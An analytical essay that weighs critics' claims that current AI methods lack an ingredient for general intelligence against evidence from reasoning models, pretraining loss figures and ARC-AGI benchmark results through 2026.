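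*How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* makes a related argument, that networks can reason systematically but nothing in their design makes them do so, and that developers' fixes are patches. The paper, which appeared in March 2026, cites neural models' persistent difficulty with ARC as precisely what its analysis predicts. Models have since nearly completed the later versions of the test. Because the paper treated the failures as evidence for its analysis, these successes count against that analysis unless its defenders can show that the newer models contain the kind of structure the older ones lacked.

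### World models learned from perception

Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for work on neural networks and now chairs the start-up AMI Labs, thinks that language models learn from the wrong material. He often supports this with a calculation, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能*. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, almost all the public text on the internet. At three bytes each, that is 60 to 90 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, with the optic nerve carrying roughly two megabytes a second, has received about 115 terabytes of visual data. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

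The arithmetic is roughly right, but the conclusion does not follow. Each second of video mostly repeats the one before, so a byte of video contains much less new information than a byte of text. People born blind grow up generally intelligent, which suggests that a large volume of visual data is not essential, although touch and movement may be. Many current models also train on images, so an argument against training on text alone applies to only part of what developers do.

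LeCun proposes that the missing ingredient is a world model, a system that predicts what the world will be like after an action. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he explained that a machine with a world model can plan by comparing the predicted results of different actions. He told Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that chain of thought is a very inefficient substitute for such internal simulation. AMI Labs has raised more than $1 billion to build these systems, so LeCun, like Amodei, has a company that depends on his being right.

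His predictions concern the physical world. At the RAISE summit in July 2026, he called language models "completely useless, essentially" for real signals such as video and industrial sensor readings, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*. According to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he pointed out in Seoul that October that no car can yet drive itself everywhere, though a teenager learns to drive in a few hours. He accepted that language models do well at programming and mathematics and attributed this to the predictable sequences in those fields. A new theorem is therefore not evidence against him, but a capable household robot might be. Teenagers have had about 16 years of seeing and moving before their first driving lesson, so a fair trial would let the machine watch a great deal of video beforehand.

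LeCun has one recent result on his side. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*, describes a study that LeCun and Randall Balestriero posted on 29 October. They reported that a small model formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. That suggests the training material can matter more than size. It does not show whether the larger model would catch up if trained on the same material, which developers who favour scaling could supply.

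### Goals and experience

Rich Sutton objects to what language models learn to do. In Patel's 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*, he treats intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. An agent with a goal acts, sees what happens and can tell whether the action helped. In pretraining, a language model learns only to predict what a person would write next. Sutton says that language models are never surprised, meaning that a model can predict a user's reply but its weights don't change when the user says something else.

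Patel objected that reinforcement learning already gives models a goal, such as solving an Olympiad problem. Sutton answered that mathematics is different because the consequences of each step can be calculated, while in the rest of the world an agent has to discover them by trying things. His answer, like LeCun's, means that mathematical successes have little bearing on his view.

Sutton gives two reasons why more scale would not help. The first is that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's settings during training, finds settings that solve the training problems, but when several solutions would work, it does not favour the one that carries over to new problems. He thinks researchers get good generalisation only by trying designs until one works. Patel objected that models can solve a growing range of problems, and Sutton replied that nobody knows what the models had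 already been trained on.

Sutton's second reason is what he calls the big world hypothesis. The world contains many other agents as complex as any single learner, so no learner can model all of it accurately. It has to approximate, and keep adjusting the approximation to the part of the world it is in. Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* applies this to synthetic data, which Sutton calls "a big mistake". Javed, his former student and the co-founder of their company Oak Lab, gives the example of a drone that navigates by echoes, as a bat does. To generate useful training data for it, engineers would first have to work out how to navigate by echoes, which is what they wanted the machine to work out.

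Neither Sutton nor Javed thinks the solution is far away. When a network trains on a single new example, it tends to lose some of what it knew, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton would give every connection its own learning rate, so that most would barely change, and would keep adding new units with random settings to replace the variety lost during training. Javed doesn't object to pretraining, but he thinks developers would have to train a new model from scratch with these algorithms, because the model must learn how to learn while it learns everything else. Their proposal therefore falls between adding to current methods and replacing them.

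Patel also asked why an existing language model could not be the starting point. Sutton granted that in principle it could, but he expected the bitter lesson to repeat itself, because people become attached to the human knowledge they start from. That may be good advice on where to invest, but it does not identify anything a pretrained network cannot learn.

In the Sequoia interview, Sutton says that nobody in the field has built a system that learns a model and then plans with it. This is too strong, because DeepMind's MuZero learned a model of each game it played and used the model to choose its moves. Javed narrows the claim to systems that discover their own abstractions. That version is more defensible but harder to test, because people will disagree about whether an abstraction is the system's own.

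### Learning on the job

After interviewing Sutton, Patel came away with a simpler version of the argument, that models cannot learn on the job. A new employee spends months learning what the clients like and how the company works, and much of the employee's value comes from this knowledge. More pretraining cannot supply it, because much of it exists only inside one firm and some of it does not exist until the work begins. A model can take notes and read them back, but it is an open question whether notes can replace learning that changes the model itself.

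Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he expected language models to reach AGI first and then build successors based on Sutton's vision, so he is not a committed opponent of scaling. He compared human data to fossil fuels, which will run out but were not a dead end for civilisation. He also suggested to Amodei that a codebase lets models largely escape the problem in programming. If so, the failure should be clearest in jobs where people carry the important knowledge in their heads.

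Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, emphasises that developers give language models new skills by building more datasets and practice environments, while people often learn skills in fields where nobody has prepared any lessons. He expects language models to level off before they transform the world, but he is much less certain than LeCun or Marcus.

A clumsy design might still be good enough to do AI research, though at great expense and with constant retraining. It could then invent the efficient learner that Byrnes and Sutton have in mind. People who agreed on these events could still disagree about whether they vindicated the scaling-suffices view, because that depends on whether the first system was generally intelligent or merely good at AI research.

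### The price of keeping five possibilities open

The belief that *something* is missing is hard to refute if it doesn't specify what. Suppose someone gives each of the five ingredients a 30% chance (an invented number) of being both necessary and missing, and treats them as independent. The chance that at least one is missing is then 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If a model's performance rules out one of the five, that chance falls only to 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. After three such refutations, it is still 51%.

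This resilience also limits how much a failure can support the general view that at least one ingredient is missing. Suppose a model that lacks continual learning would fail a certain test 90% of the time, while a model that has it would fail 40% of the time for ordinary engineering reasons. A failure then favours the specific hypothesis, that continual learning is missing, by 0.9 / 0.4, or 2.25 to 1. But under the general view, the chance that continual learning is among the missing ingredients is only 0.30 / 0.83, or 36%. The probability of failure is then 0.36 × 0.9 + 0.64 × 0.4 = 0.58, so a failure favours the general view by just 0.58 / 0.4, or 1.45 to 1. A success would count 6 to 1 against the specific hypothesis and about 1.4 to 1 against the general one. The possibility that four other ingredients are missing is therefore a reason to discount a failure as much as a success.

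Longer lists make this worse. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) cites a proposal with six pillars of general intelligence, and *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) draws 23 separate constraints from AI research, anthropology, law and economics. If each of 23 independent requirements had just a 10% chance of being missing, the chance that at least one was missing would be 91%, because the list is so long. Refuting one requirement would lower that chance only to 90%. However, Bakshi also attaches five predictions to the theory, each with a named family of benchmarks and a condition that would disconfirm it. A single result can make a prediction of this kind more or less credible.

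The requirements are also not fully independent. LeCun told Gamble that the true mark of intelligence is solving new problems without training for them, which is close to Chollet's definition, and the kind of agent Sutton wants would learn on the job. If all five requirements were the same ingredient under different names, the chance that it was missing would be 30% instead of 83%, and one decisive success would refute the whole view. The doubters' agreement therefore strengthens their case less than five separate arguments would, and success on any one test would count more heavily against the general view.

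The hypotheses are easiest to test one at a time. The first entry in the table's last column is close to what Chollet told Patel would change his mind. The others are inferences from the arguments.

| Missing ingredient | Predicted failure | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient acquisition of skills (Chollet) | Models need far more examples or attempts than people on tasks unlike their training data | Many cases of human-level efficiency on private tasks of varied kinds, without practice on similar ones |
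| Symbols and explicit world models (Marcus) | Elementary mistakes persist in every generation when familiar parts appear in new arrangements | On fresh, easy questions, a network without symbolic tools errs no more often than ordinary adults |
| World models learned from perception (LeCun) | Models cannot use raw sensor data to plan actions in unfamiliar places | A robot run by a model of the present kind does chores in homes new to it after a few hours' practice |
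| Goals and learning from experience (Sutton) | Models do not get beyond what human data and human-built practice can teach | An agent built on a language model masters a real-world skill by trial and error that nobody knew how to teach |
| Continual learning (Patel, Byrnes) | After six months in a job, a model is hardly better at it than in the first week | A model improves over months in an ordinary job as much as a new employee does, and keeps its earlier skills |

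## Whether reasoning training and tools already supply the missing ingredient

Unlike GPT-3 in 2020, the models of 2026 reason at length before they answer, keep notes, and write and run programs. Two people can agree about every test score and still move their beliefs about the current paradigm in opposite directions, depending on whether they count these abilities as part of it. Someone who does will see the paradigm continuing to succeed, while someone who thinks the paradigm is next-word prediction on ever more text will see developers adding what the critics said was missing.

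### What changed with o3

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced results for o3, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to produce long chains of thought. On the original ARC puzzles o3 scored 75.7% within the test's $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Chollet called the result a "step-function increase in AI capabilities" (quoted in Willison, 2024) and pointed out that the GPT models had taken four years to get from 0%, with GPT-3, to 5%, with GPT-4o.

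Chollet had told Patel earlier that year that language models could not build a new program when no stored one fitted, but he thought o3 could. He guessed that it searched among possible chains of thought, in effect writing a program in ordinary language for each puzzle. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) develop this account in *ARC Prize 2025*, where they call the cycle of drafting, checking and revising a refinement loop. On one puzzle Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning, while Deep Think, a mode that reasons for longer, used 138,000. They rank the invention and scaling of this kind of reasoning alongside that of the transformer.

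Some very small networks support Chollet's reading. The Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters and no pretraining, repeatedly revises its own answer. It scored 45% on the original ARC, so GPT-4o's 5% was probably not due to a lack of size. But a network that small can do little besides such puzzles, which makes ARC look like a narrower test than its reputation suggests.

OpenAI included ARC's public training puzzles in o3's training. This is their intended use, but some of o3's gain over GPT-4o may have come from practice with the format. The highest score also required roughly 43 million words of reasoning per puzzle. Chollet wrote a few weeks later that passing the test showed more than zero fluid intelligence (the ability to handle unfamiliar problems) but gave little indication of how much.

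Better evidence came out two years later. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, compared models' pretraining loss with their scores on an index of general capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
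| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predict text almost equally well, yet o3 scores 22 points above GPT-4o. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5, a larger model without reasoning training, gained only 10 points. Scaling up the 2020 recipe therefore raised the score less than adding a new stage of training did.

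A proponent of scaling can use the same table. On a line drawn through GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, a model with no reasoning training would reach o3's 149 at a loss of about 0.84, and OpenAI's models have since gone below 0.8. Two points are a poor basis for a line, but the calculation leaves open the possibility that reinforcement learning only achieved sooner, and at lower cost, what pretraining would have achieved anyway.

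OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes the field's other methods as mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from pretraining (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). According to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, he also holds that GPT-4's level of pretraining made chain-of-thought reasoning effective and so led to the o-series. This is plausible, since reinforcement learning can only reward good reasoning that a model already produces occasionally. If Pachocki is right, o3 needed both pretraining and reinforcement learning, and it makes little sense to credit only one of them.

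The wider record has the same problem. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the group's capability index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and loosely links the change to the arrival of reasoning models. But *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, also from Epoch AI, points out that heavier reinforcement learning, visible reasoning and more computation per answer all arrived within a few months of one another, which makes their effects hard to separate. One of the four measures in that analysis, based on programming tests that allow five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Recent reinforcement learning has probably not focused on those conditions, but if reasoning training had supplied the missing ingredient for general intelligence, it should have helped there too.

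### The notes that Astra wrote

GPT-6 Astra's success in September 2026 looked different because observers could read some of what the model was doing. ARC Prize published samples of Astra's notes from the plain harness. In one game, Astra wrote "L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1" to record the level, the rotation of a hub and the length of a coloured mechanism. It wrote plans in the same style, such as "retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" for two changes to be made in that order. Nobody had given it this notation, which ARC Prize calls an algebraic shorthand that is less than a programming language.

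In a separate trial with a harness that let it run code, Astra wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a route-finder, added rules for combat and a model of the moving patrols, and then wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened.

Marcus responded the same day in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, and he found it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product explicitly created and used them. He called his reaction very tentative. He saw the ability's robustness as the key question, and he expected plenty of trouble on open-ended real-world tasks. Nine months earlier, he had argued that language models would probably never deliver the revolution their developers promised, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025).

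### Did the symbols have to be built in?

Marcus claims that a generally intelligent system must have symbols and explicit models of the world. He also claims that neural networks will not acquire these from more data and computing power, so developers have to combine the networks with something else. Astra's notes support the first claim, but they support the second only if the symbols came from somewhere other than training.

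He generally makes both claims in his earlier texts. In 2018 he wrote that deep learning must be supplemented by other techniques to reach AGI. In 2020 he published a blueprint for a hybrid system and contrasted it with general-purpose learning on ever more data and compute. In *Yann LeCun, longtime critic of neurosymbolic approaches, changes teams*, Marcus describes that hybrid as a combination of neural networks and logical or symbolic approaches. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus likewise define neurosymbolic AI as the integration of neural networks with symbolic reasoning and argue against the idea that "scaling is all you need".

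Marcus did not insist on one design. He says in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that a good hybrid picks the right tools for the job, and that the approach is only a starting point. So it would be unfair to say that he wanted programmers to write every domain's rules by hand. Still, people design hybrids, and Marcus offered them as the alternative to scaling. He did not predict that training a larger network would produce one.

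He has also broadened what he counts as neurosymbolic. His essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* cited those two models as support for his view because they could call a code interpreter. According to PulseAugur's *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he later cited Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, because the software around the model contains conventional code. These cases fit the blueprint fairly well because programmers wrote the interpreter and the surrounding software, whereas in Astra's case the model wrote the symbols.

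The available evidence suggests that Astra learned to write compact symbolic notes. OpenAI credits the model to pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment research, none of which is a hand-built symbolic component. ARC Prize had already seen similar but less precise and less dense notes from other models, as we would expect if the skill grows with training. Pretraining data also contains plenty of algebra, computer code and chess notation for the model to imitate. OpenAI may have deliberately rewarded compact notes, but the model would still have learned to write them through training.

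Marcus may well have been right about what such systems need, but his view of how to get it looks weaker than it did. Richard Sutton's advice on how to get it looks better. He told Nature that adding a symbolic, "more manually crafted element is probably a mistake".

This isn't decisive, for two reasons. First, a model that writes down a rule may still misapply it, and we can't tell from its notes whether the network itself handles variables in the systematic way Marcus has in mind. Astra also did much better when the harness preserved its hidden reasoning, so the notes captured only part of what it had worked out. Second, structure that people design can still help. Marcus cites a robotics experiment by Timothy Duggan and colleagues in which a neurosymbolic system succeeded 78% of the time on an unseen four-block version of a task. Two learned models that turn images and instructions into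 movements failed completely, and the neurosymbolic system used almost a hundred times less energy.

I judge that Astra's shorthand, considered separately from its score, favours the scaling-suffices view over Marcus's version of the missing-ingredient view by a factor of 2 to 4. It favours scaling over the missing-ingredient view as a whole by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.6. Chollet, LeCun, Sutton and Patel had not said that a trained model would be unable to write symbols, so the shorthand is very little evidence against their versions.

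### How much of the progress was scale?

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote in December that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities, though he still called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The article came with an unusual disclosure that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. His colleague Sam McCandlish, another scaling-law researcher, drew the same lesson, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The operation counts include reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, but the disclosure covers only "most" of the models, so the largest may have used more.

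This seems to conflict with the "Big Blob of Compute" hypothesis of Dario Amodei, Kaplan's chief executive, in which clever techniques matter little. Both could be true if the progress consists of many small efficiency gains with no single clever idea behind them, but neither man's figures show that it does.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency across the industry improves about sixfold a year. The compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, so effective compute grows about 24-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 56% of that growth (log 6 / log 24).

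That 56% is less exact than it looks. Keeping ever larger clusters of chips busy takes hard engineering work, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that the usual accounts record the result as growth in compute. Estimates also depend on whose progress they measure. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* gets a figure ten times as high by measuring how quickly later models match an earlier one with less compute. A critic replied that some of the earlier models had wasted compute, which makes catching up with them look like rapid progress.

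These numbers have a deeper problem as evidence about missing ingredients. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a reduction in the compute needed to reach a given capability. This definition assumes that the old software would have reached that capability with enough compute. If an old method levels off below the target, no multiple of its compute is equivalent to the new method, and "sixfold" has no meaning. So the estimate cannot show whether a new algorithm reduced the compute needed for a capability or made possible one that the old software could not have reached with any amount of compute.

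OpenAI's recent pretraining shows how hard it is to tell whether reasoning training and tools supply the missing ingredient. Its pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, infers that, apart from GPT-4.5, nearly all the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from work done after pretraining. Since early 2026 the loss has fallen about seven times faster than before, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). Astra therefore came out while pretraining was improving quickly, unlike o3, which came out during the lull. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Even if the surge is real, the graph plots loss against dates. A plot against training compute would help here, and Raschka (2026) asks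 for one in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

This evidence rules out one meaning of "scaling suffices", that developers only need to run a fixed recipe on more chips. Progress has not happened that way since at least 2024. The evidence does not rule out the meaning used here, which also allows for ordinary engineering, but "ordinary engineering" now has to cover more than half of the improvement. If it covers whatever developers invent next, no observation could count against the view that scaling suffices.

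### Fixing the paradigm at a date

The remedy is to write down what the paradigm contains on a given date and score only later results against that list. Take two dates, with the likelihood ratios again as judgements:

| Date fixed | What the paradigm contains | o3's ARC result | Astra's shorthand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2020 | Pretraining on text, larger networks, examples in the prompt | 0.2 to 0.5 | About 1, once o3 has been counted |
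| January 2026 | The same, plus reinforcement learning for reasoning, written notes and code execution | No weight, since the list already includes it | 1.1 to 1.6 |

Under the 2020 list, o3 is evidence that something was missing, because a new kind of training immediately raised a score that years of larger GPT models had hardly changed. The ratio would be lower if o3 had not been trained on similar puzzles, and if we would not also expect slow progress when scaling works but is unaffordable. Under the 2026 list, o3 cannot count as evidence for scaling, because whoever drew up the list already knew that o3 had worked. People who cite o3 as a triumph of the current paradigm are scoring it with a list written after the result was known.

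The list also needs a test for what counts as ordinary engineering. One reasonable test is to give the listed methods more compute and see whether they approach the new result. If they do, the change only saved compute. If they level off well short of it, the change was a new ingredient and should count in favor of the missing-ingredient view, even when the developer is a company that believes in scaling. Often nobody outside the company can run the comparison, and then the change should be listed as "unknown", as Astra's pretraining should be for now.

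Harnesses should be dated too, because developers tend to build their features into the product. In late 2025 the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% by wrapping it in a refinement loop, which increased the cost per puzzle from 81 cents to $31. Chollet and colleagues expected developers to move general versions of such loops into their own systems, where a later observer would see only a better model.

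According to their report, by January 2026 AI could reliably automate a task without new science if pretraining covered the necessary knowledge and something could check the answers, but AGI still needed new ideas, such as a way to separate reasoning from knowledge. At the end of the year, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) went further in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They find it plausible that further training of existing pretrained models would be enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher. A developer could test that by keeping the pretrained model fixed and changing only what comes after pretraining.

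## Performance on unfamiliar tasks

A model that has practised a kind of problem many thousands of times may do well at it whether or not current methods can reach general intelligence. Its performance on tasks it has never practised should be better evidence of whether they can. The ARC-AGI series, the longest-running attempt to collect such tasks, has had three versions since 2019, and the best models have now nearly completed each one. They took five years to reach 87.5% on the first version and about six months to reach 99.9% on the third.

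### Grids, harder grids and games

ARC-AGI-1 consists of the coloured grid puzzles that Chollet introduced in 2019. Each grid has up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and the solver gets two attempts at each answer. Chollet and colleagues report that two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. Programs did badly for years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, a team reached 53.5% with a network that continued training during the test.

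ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the format but used rules that combine several steps or give shapes a symbolic meaning. People take about 300 seconds to solve one of these puzzles, compared with 30 seconds for the older ones.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. In one game, the player moves around a map and must change a symbol to match another. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned on earlier ones. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked that the games differed, and considered two games too alike if one program could play both and was less than half as long as two separate programs.

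To keep the tasks unfamiliar, ARC Prize divides each version of its benchmark into three sets. Anyone can study the public tasks. ARC Prize tests commercial models on the semi-private tasks, which could leak because it has to send them to the companies' servers. It keeps the fully private tasks for its own competition and a few partners.

Keeping some grid puzzles private did not protect them completely, because they resembled the public ones. A developer could have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked, without ever seeing a private puzzle. Chollet and colleagues suspect that something like this has happened, by accident or on purpose. When they tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, its reasoning used ARC's colour codes for green (3) and magenta (6), although the prompt had mentioned neither the codes nor ARC.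 Its training evidently included a lot of ARC data, but this doesn't show how much the data helped.

ARC-AGI-3 has only 25 public games, which are easier than the rest. The 55 semi-private and 55 fully private games mostly use mechanics that the public ones lack.

### Counting moves

A player can eventually finish many games by trying everything, so ARC-AGI-3 counts moves. For each completed level, ARC Prize takes a human baseline, h, divides it by the model's number of moves, a, and squares the result:

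level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

If the baseline for a level is 10 moves and the model takes 100, it scores 1% for that level. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. A game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, and the final score is the average over all games. Thinking does not lower the score, because only moves that affect the game count.

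This formula makes weak players look worse than they are. Suppose a model finishes only the first level of every five-level game and takes four times as many moves as the baseline. Its score is (1/4)² × 1/15, or 0.4%, which is what Gemini 3.1 Pro scored when the test came out. A model that scores near zero may still have understood something, so a rise from 0.4% to 60% may reflect a smaller improvement in ability than it seems to.

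The human baseline is also easy to misread, because a model that matches it on every level has done better than a typical tester. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, 486 members of the public made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize considered a game for the test only if at least two of them finished it. ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people finished each game, though a typical person would fail several. The baseline for a level is the median number of moves among those who completed it, which leaves out everyone who got stuck.

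### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, no frontier model scored above 0.50%. The table gives later scores for the standard harness, in which a model keeps only what it writes in its replies, and for harnesses that use the developer's own memory features.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
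| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC Prize does not say which harness produced Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but the gap between that score and 81.2% suggests it included Anthropic's memory features. OpenAI ran the 38.3% test itself.

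The most widely repeated comparison in September was between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) points out that these scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, OpenAI's models rose from 0.2% in March to 7.8% in July, 62.7% in September and 70.3% in November. With the company's memory features, they rose from 38.3% in July to 99.9% in September, but this comparison may also be unfair, because OpenAI may have measured the 38.3% on the easier public games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a threefold gain, whereas 38.3% is nearly five times 7.8%. The rise is steep in every comparison, but scores on the standard harness still have room to improve.

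The early failures looked like good evidence for Chollet's account of language models, in which they fetch stored programs and cannot build new ones. For ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, researchers went through 160 replays and reasoning traces from two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. They found three common failures:

- **The model noticed an effect but did not find the rule behind it.** In a game called cd82, the player turns a bucket and dips it in paint to copy a pattern. Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth move that one key turned the bucket, and by its sixth that another key applied paint. It never combined the two into a plan.
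- **The model mistook the game for one it knew.** GPT-5.5 treated cd82 as a game about falling sand and another game as Breakout, and it wasted moves on rules that did not apply.
- **The model won a level without understanding why.** Opus 4.7 cleared the first level of one game in 37 moves while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. It kept this belief on the second level, where it no longer worked, and never recovered.

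Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it confidently, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea but did not commit to it.

By late July, GPT-5.6 Sol was completing all six levels of cd82 when OpenAI's harness preserved its reasoning. No frontier model on ARC Prize's leaderboard had got past the first level. Practice may have helped, since cd82 is a public game. But the result suggests that some earlier failures happened because models didn't retain a theory from one move to the next, which is a less fundamental problem than being unable to form one.

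Astra's efficiency with moves was a bigger surprise. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), which covers a trial with six games, described a clear divide between people and AI on this measure. The winning program in that trial used 255,964 moves to complete 18 levels. Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels, which ARC Prize had not expected, and used 51.7% fewer moves per level on average with OpenAI's memory features. ARC Prize now describes an almost all-or-nothing pattern, in which a frontier model that understands a game generally plays it about as efficiently as people do. Under Chollet's definition of intelligence, this efficiency counts for more than the headline score.

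Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses. This supports the unaffordable-scaling hypothesis, but only weakly, because prices for a given level of ability have tended to fall.

### How much of the score belongs to the harness?

With OpenAI's harness, which preserves hidden reasoning and condenses long histories, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level of reasoning effort, including "none". With the standard harness, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7% at the same settings.

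The "none" setting helps explain the gap. OpenAI's harness raised Astra's score on that setting from 35.2% to 96.7%. Most of that gain presumably came from a fuller record of the game, since "none" should leave little hidden reasoning to preserve. On the standard harness, "none" also beat "low", which scored 17.5%. With hidden reasoning off, the model probably put more of its reasoning in its visible replies, which the standard harness keeps.

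ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to pass with the standard harness. That harness is better for comparing models from different companies. But the human testers remembered what they had seen and thought on earlier moves, so a harness with memory gives a fairer comparison with people. Chollet's suggested rule, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, is sensible. It excludes any harness that was made for the test or contains knowledge of it, but allows general settings that every customer can use.

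An early experiment shows why the rule matters. Researchers at Duke University built a harness while working on three public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but on yet another the model scored 0% with or without it. Such a result partly measures how well the researchers' strategies happen to fit the game. OpenAI's features are available to all its customers and were useful long before ARC-AGI-3, so the 99.9% is a fair measure of what the current paradigm can do on this test.

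### When the designers choose what models fail

ARC Prize designs its tests to be easy for people and hard for AI, so low scores at launch are almost no evidence on whether scaling suffices. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose designers consider many kinds of test, all easy for ordinary adults, and today's best model would fail 20% of them if scaling suffices and 40% if an ingredient is missing. A failure on a randomly chosen test would have a likelihood ratio of 0.20/0.40 = 0.5, which favours the missing-ingredient view by 2 to 1. But if the designers discard every test the model passes, the chance that it fails the published test is close to 100% under both views, and the ratio is close to 1.

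Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 specialist questions. Its designers removed any question that an AI model answered correctly during testing, according to Neuroscience News' *Humanity's Last Exam*. Early scores were low because of that rule.

How hard it is to find a suitable test can still be informative. In the example, if scaling suffices, designers would need to consider five kinds of test on average to find one that the model fails, compared with two and a half if an ingredient is missing. Chollet has proposed a similar criterion for AGI, that nobody can any longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. It would help if designers published the ideas they discarded, which they seldom do. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test the invention of new ideas. If most adults would also struggle with the new tasks, that would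 suggest that tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI have become difficult to find.

Results after launch are better evidence, because the designers cannot select for them. Suppose the chance that some model matches the human baseline within a year is 0.45 if scaling suffices and 0.20 if an ingredient is missing. A success then favours scaling by 0.45/0.20, or 2.25 to 1. Failure would have favoured the missing-ingredient view by 0.80/0.55, or about 1.5 to 1. How the models succeed also matters. If they had won by trying hundreds of thousands of moves, as the program in the 2025 trial did, their success would have been very weak evidence about Chollet's hypothesis.

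### Did the developers practise for it?

The most serious objection to Astra's result is that OpenAI may have trained it on similar games. Specialised systems can score well on ARC tests. When Poetiq did well on ARC-AGI-2, an observer objected that its method might not transfer to real work. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports Poetiq's reply that its ARC solver was specialised but the system behind it was general. In the 2026 competition, the winning entry on ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56%, and a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. Neither result required a system that could also write software or prove theorems.

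ARC Prize tries to exclude specialised systems from its official leaderboard, but it cannot inspect a company's training data. OpenAI was certainly paying attention to the test by July. Models from Google and Anthropic also scored above 97% within ten weeks of Astra's release. This could mean that all three companies' models had enough general ability to score that high, or that all three companies had started training their models for the test.

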